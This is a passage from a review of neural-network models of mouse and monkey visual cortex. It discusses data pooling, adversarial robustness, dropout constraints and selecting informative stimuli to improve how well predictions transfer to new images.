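The models trained from scratch also eventually reached 0.55 on the striped patches, so a model doesn't need data from many mice to transfer this well. Pooling data across mice clearly saves recording time in each new animal. Both versions learned their features from neural responses to video, which may be why both transferred. The control cannot test that explanation, because it also learned from neural data.

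#### Mice, early visual areas or more data?

Wang and colleagues attribute the accuracy of their models mainly to the amount of data. Removing the part that tracks gaze or the part that tracks behaviour lowered accuracy by less than 3 per cent. Changing the measure of error that training minimises had the largest effect of any design choice they report, at 9.6 per cent. The data from a single mouse covered 76 minutes of video, or about 137,000 frames at 30 frames per second, although neighbouring frames look much alike. By comparison, MacaqueITBench has 8,233 photographs.

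The brain area seems to matter less, at least within the mouse. Models of single recording sessions predicted three higher visual areas about as well as V1 (p = 0.45). But that test used only four mice, and because it used natural video, it doesn't show whether predictions for higher areas transfer equally well to noise or striped patches. Higher visual areas in the mouse are also not a close substitute for monkey IT.

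Monkey experiments with a similar approach record far fewer neurons, though they don't use far fewer images. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, recorded about 50 V4 neurons in each of 44 sessions with three macaques, using some 78,000 different images. They trained a group of small networks to predict the recordings from the features of a standard ResNet-50, then averaged the networks' predictions. The averaged predictions explained 60 per cent of the explainable variance in new sessions, compared with 45 per cent for a linear mapping from ResNet-50.

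Cowley and colleagues then compressed this model into a small one for each neuron and used the small models to find images that should excite the neurons. The best of 500,000 photographs drove the neurons to about 2.4 times their average response. Synthetic images drove them to about 2.5 times, although the models had predicted a clear advantage for these images. They conclude that the models were overconfident outside the range of natural images. When the team slightly altered photographs to raise or lower a neuron's response, the models correctly predicted the direction of change.

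Training on neural data therefore also helps in monkeys, but some error on unfamiliar images remains. The mouse and monkey studies differ in species, brain area, number of neurons and type of stimulus, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains the better transfer in mice. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), reports that models of V1 and IT can also be compressed, but this result concerns model size, not transfer.

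Large models of the human brain have mostly transferred to new people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicted fMRI responses in four further studies without any retraining. Its predictions were closer to the group's average response than most individual participants' recordings were, but this comparison favors the model because each person's recording contains noise and the model's predictions do not. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) presents a model that adapts to a new person from example images and responses, with no further training. It handles only still natural images, and its developers acknowledge that their data may lack diversity. Neither result shows how well these models would predict responses to a new kind of image, such as gratings.

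### Starting from a robust network

Adversarial training changes the features available to the regression, so it acts first on errors in the network. It raised the scores of V4 models on synthetic images, made predictions more stable under invisible changes to the image, and gave better control of neurons in IT. The case for it rests partly on the belief that the brain barely reacts to such changes, which one experiment has tested in a monkey.

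In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in macaque IT. They first modeled the sites with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used it to design small changes to photographs that should alter each site's response as much as possible. Over six days, they repeatedly showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, retrained the whole model on the responses, and designed better changes for the next day.

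The size of a change is calculated as in McNeal and Ratan Murty's work. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. Fifty people trying to detect changes of size 1 were right 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, but the IT sites responded to changes of that size. On average, a change of about 4 made a picture from a site's least preferred category drive the site as strongly as one from its favourite category. At size 10, the altered pictures evoked 310 spikes per second, against 216 for the favourite category.

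To compare neurons with networks, Guo and colleagues divided each shift by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. Units in a standard ResNet-50 shifted by more than ten standard deviations on average, and the IT sites shifted about a tenth as much. Units in two robust networks shifted slightly less than the IT sites. The IT figure is a minimum, because the researchers had only an approximate model of the neurons but could calculate the worst change for a network unit directly.

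A good model of IT should therefore respond a little to invisible changes, and very strong adversarial training may suppress this response too much. Guo and colleagues compared networks trained to withstand changes of different sizes, and the one trained at size 2 matched IT best on all three of their criteria. Ren and Bashivan also found that moderate training worked best in V4. But the sensitivity measurements come from one monkey, and they show how much the sites respond, not whether robust networks respond to the same changes.

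#### Where robustness did not help

The 2026 abstract by Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, looks at networks that perform well on unfamiliar images, whether because of adversarial training or something else. If networks with 76 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs usually reach 40 per cent on pictures with altered textures, one that reaches 47 per cent has an effective robustness of 7 points.

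The link between robustness and similarity to V4 and IT appeared only for synthetic images, so a benchmark built from photographs would not have revealed it. The comparison used representational similarity, with no fitted weights, so the advantage must come from the networks' features or the choice of stimuli. The link is also a correlation across 70 existing networks that differ in other ways, so it does not show that making a given network more robust would improve its match to IT.

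Adversarial training did not remove the reliance on backgrounds that Linsley and colleagues found, and it only partly improved late-layer metamers. Neurons can also be controlled without it. The V4 models that correctly predicted the effects of small changes to photographs began from a standard ResNet-50 and learned the rest from many recording sessions. Standard networks may therefore do poorly in control experiments partly because they are fitted to too little neural data.

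### Constraining the model

A second approach limits the solutions that training can reach. In an ordinary encoding model, these limits apply to the regression, whereas in a digital twin they affect both the features and the weights, because a single training run sets both.

Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Neurons*, tested whether a twin of mouse visual cortex reproduces the geometry of population activity. They measured how quickly the variance of predicted V1 responses falls from one principal component to the next, using the exponent $\alpha$ described earlier. If $\alpha$ is too low, a tiny change in the image can alter the population's response abruptly. For responses to change smoothly, $\alpha$ must exceed

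$$1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which the images vary. The limit is 1.25 for a set of images that varies in eight ways, and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in very many. Recordings from real mice gave 1.04 for natural images. The twin gave 0.82, although it predicted individual neurons well.

The researchers tried a series of changes:

| Change to the twin | Accuracy on single neurons | $\alpha$ for natural images |
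|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.82 |
| Fitting only neurons with reliable responses | Higher | No improvement |
| Using a different V1 dataset | Higher | No improvement |
| Using a transformer and the different V1 dataset | Higher | No improvement |
| Training on correlations between neurons | Much lower | 0.93 |
| Switching off 40 per cent of units at random during training | Lower | 1.06 |

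Dropout, which switches off units at random, stops a network from relying on any single unit. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the training images while keeping the recorded responses the same also raised $\alpha$. This teaches the model that small changes to an image should barely change the response. Adversarial training does much the same with changes designed to mislead the model.

Both methods lowered accuracy on single neurons, so someone choosing a twin by this usual measure would have rejected the ones with more realistic geometry. With dropout, the twin also correctly ranked three visual areas by how well their responses distinguish objects, but it put a fourth area last, although experiments had placed it first.

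Even with dropout, the twin's predicted responses to gratings did not vary smoothly. Its tuning curves matched the recorded ones for the oriented patterns in its training data, but not for the gratings used in the other experiment. Liscai and colleagues point out that predicting a neuron's preferred orientation is not enough, because the geometry depends on the whole tuning curve. One of the foundation model's best results was that, for the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest predicted tuning, its preferred orientations were a median of 4 degrees from the measured ones, but this is little evidence that it predicted the rest of each curve correctly.

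Dropout doesn't necessarily make a model's geometry more realistic. Lima and colleagues found $\alpha$ above the biological value in their twins' internal activity, so a change that raises it further could make them worse. Liscai and colleagues compared their twin with recordings from different mice. They showed that its population statistics became more realistic, but did not show that its predictions for particular neurons transferred better.

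Anatomy provides another constraint. In *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex*, Luconi, Liscai and colleagues (2025) noticed that current digital twins reproduce simple differences between areas, such as receptive field size, but not how neural populations come to represent an object regardless of its appearance. They therefore predicted each area from a different depth of the shared core, following the order of areas in the cortex. This reproduced the changes between areas better than predicting every area from the last layer, and better than altering the architecture, regularisation or training objective.

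This remedy addresses the error of using features from the wrong layer. Ren and Bashivan gained almost nothing on synthetic images by choosing a layer separately for each V4 site. The results may differ because their network was already fixed, whereas assigning brain areas to depths before training can shape what each layer learns. The two studies also measured different things, and a model that better matches population-level changes does not necessarily predict a neuron's responses to unfamiliar images better.

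### Choosing more informative images

The most direct way to reduce mapping error is to choose images in which low-variance features vary more. In the example of outline and grain, where grain has a hundredth of outline's variance, 25 photographs left a typical error of 3 in the grain weight. Adding another 25 photographs would lower the error only to about 2.1, whereas adding 25 images in which grain had a variance of 1 would lower it to 0.3. Reaching 0.3 with photographs alone would take 2,500.

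Cowley and Pillow (2020), in *High-contrast “gaudy” images improve the training of deep neural network models*, derived which image an experimenter should show next. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and the response is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the squared values of feature $k$ over the images already shown. A new image with feature values $x_k$ is then expected to reduce the total squared error in the weights by

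$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_k x_k^2/S_k^2}{1+\sum_k x_k^2/S_k}$$

After the 25 photographs, $S$ is 25 for outline and 0.25 for grain, and $\sigma^2$ is 2.25. Adding an image with an outline value of 1 and no grain reduces the squared error by about 0.0035, while adding one with a grain value of 1 and no outline reduces it by 7.2, from about 9.1 to 1.9. The formula doesn't use the responses or the current weights, so an experimenter can choose the images before recording anything. However, it counts errors in all weights equally and could favour patterns too fine for the animal to see.

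Searching for ideal images is computationally difficult, so Cowley and Pillow instead set every colour value in a photograph to its maximum or minimum, depending on whether it was above or below the picture's average. The resulting "gaudy" images have at most eight colours and very strong edges. In simulations with artificial networks in place of V4, a nonlinear mapping learned faster from an equal mix of gaudy and ordinary images than from ordinary images alone.

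Gaudy images did not improve predictions when the mapping was linear, as it usually is. Cowley and Pillow's explanation is that the simulated responses were not a linear function of the features. Testing on ordinary photographs could also have contributed, since errors along neglected directions have little effect on predictions for those images. A linear mapping might still have improved on unusual images, where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

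Cowley and colleagues later tested the idea on real V4 neurons. Besides gaudy images, they showed the photographs, out of 500,000 candidates, on which their group of small networks disagreed most. Using the 30 sessions that included both these selected images and random photographs, they compared models trained on equal numbers of each. The models trained on selected images better predicted responses to ordinary photographs, even though many of the selected images looked nothing like the test set. Because the numbers were equal, the improvement did not come from more data, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the gaudy images from that of the images chosen by disagreement.

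Guo and colleagues' retraining on altered photographs points to the same conclusion. Between the second and sixth days, as the number of samples rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the effect of an invisible change on IT sites grew 2.7-fold. The experiment had no control that added only ordinary photographs, so it can't separate the effect of more data from that of better-chosen data. Neither experiment measured how much a better fitting set helps a fixed network with a linear mapping predict responses to an entirely new kind of image.

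### More recordings or a different model?

Recording time is scarce. Cowley and Pillow describe a typical experiment as about two hours a day for 30 days, with 500 to 1,000 different images a day. At that rate, showing the 2,500 photographs needed to determine the grain weight would take three to five days, while showing the 25 chosen images would take a small part of one session. Selecting images takes computing time but no extra recording time, so it's hard to justify filling every session with random photographs.

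Pooling data requires a lot of recording at the start. The mouse core took more than 900 minutes of recording and saved at least 30 minutes in each new mouse, so counting only recording time, the savings match the initial recording after about 30 mice. Pooling is more useful when time with an animal is limited. In one project, the researchers had to record from a single mouse before dissecting its brain to map the connections, and they had an average of 42 minutes of data per scan. The shared core raised the median score from between 0.48 and 0.65 to between 0.58 and 0.76.

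Replacing the backbone with a published robust network and adding a constraint to the regression are both worth trying first, because neither needs new recordings. But switching between existing networks may help little, since in Harel's tests the differences between models were generally smaller than the drop in their performance on new stimuli. More recordings can't add a feature that the network lacks unless they are also used to train the network, as they were in mice. Refitting the regression on a modest set of the new images can help a laboratory choose between changing the network and recording more before it commits to weeks of recording.
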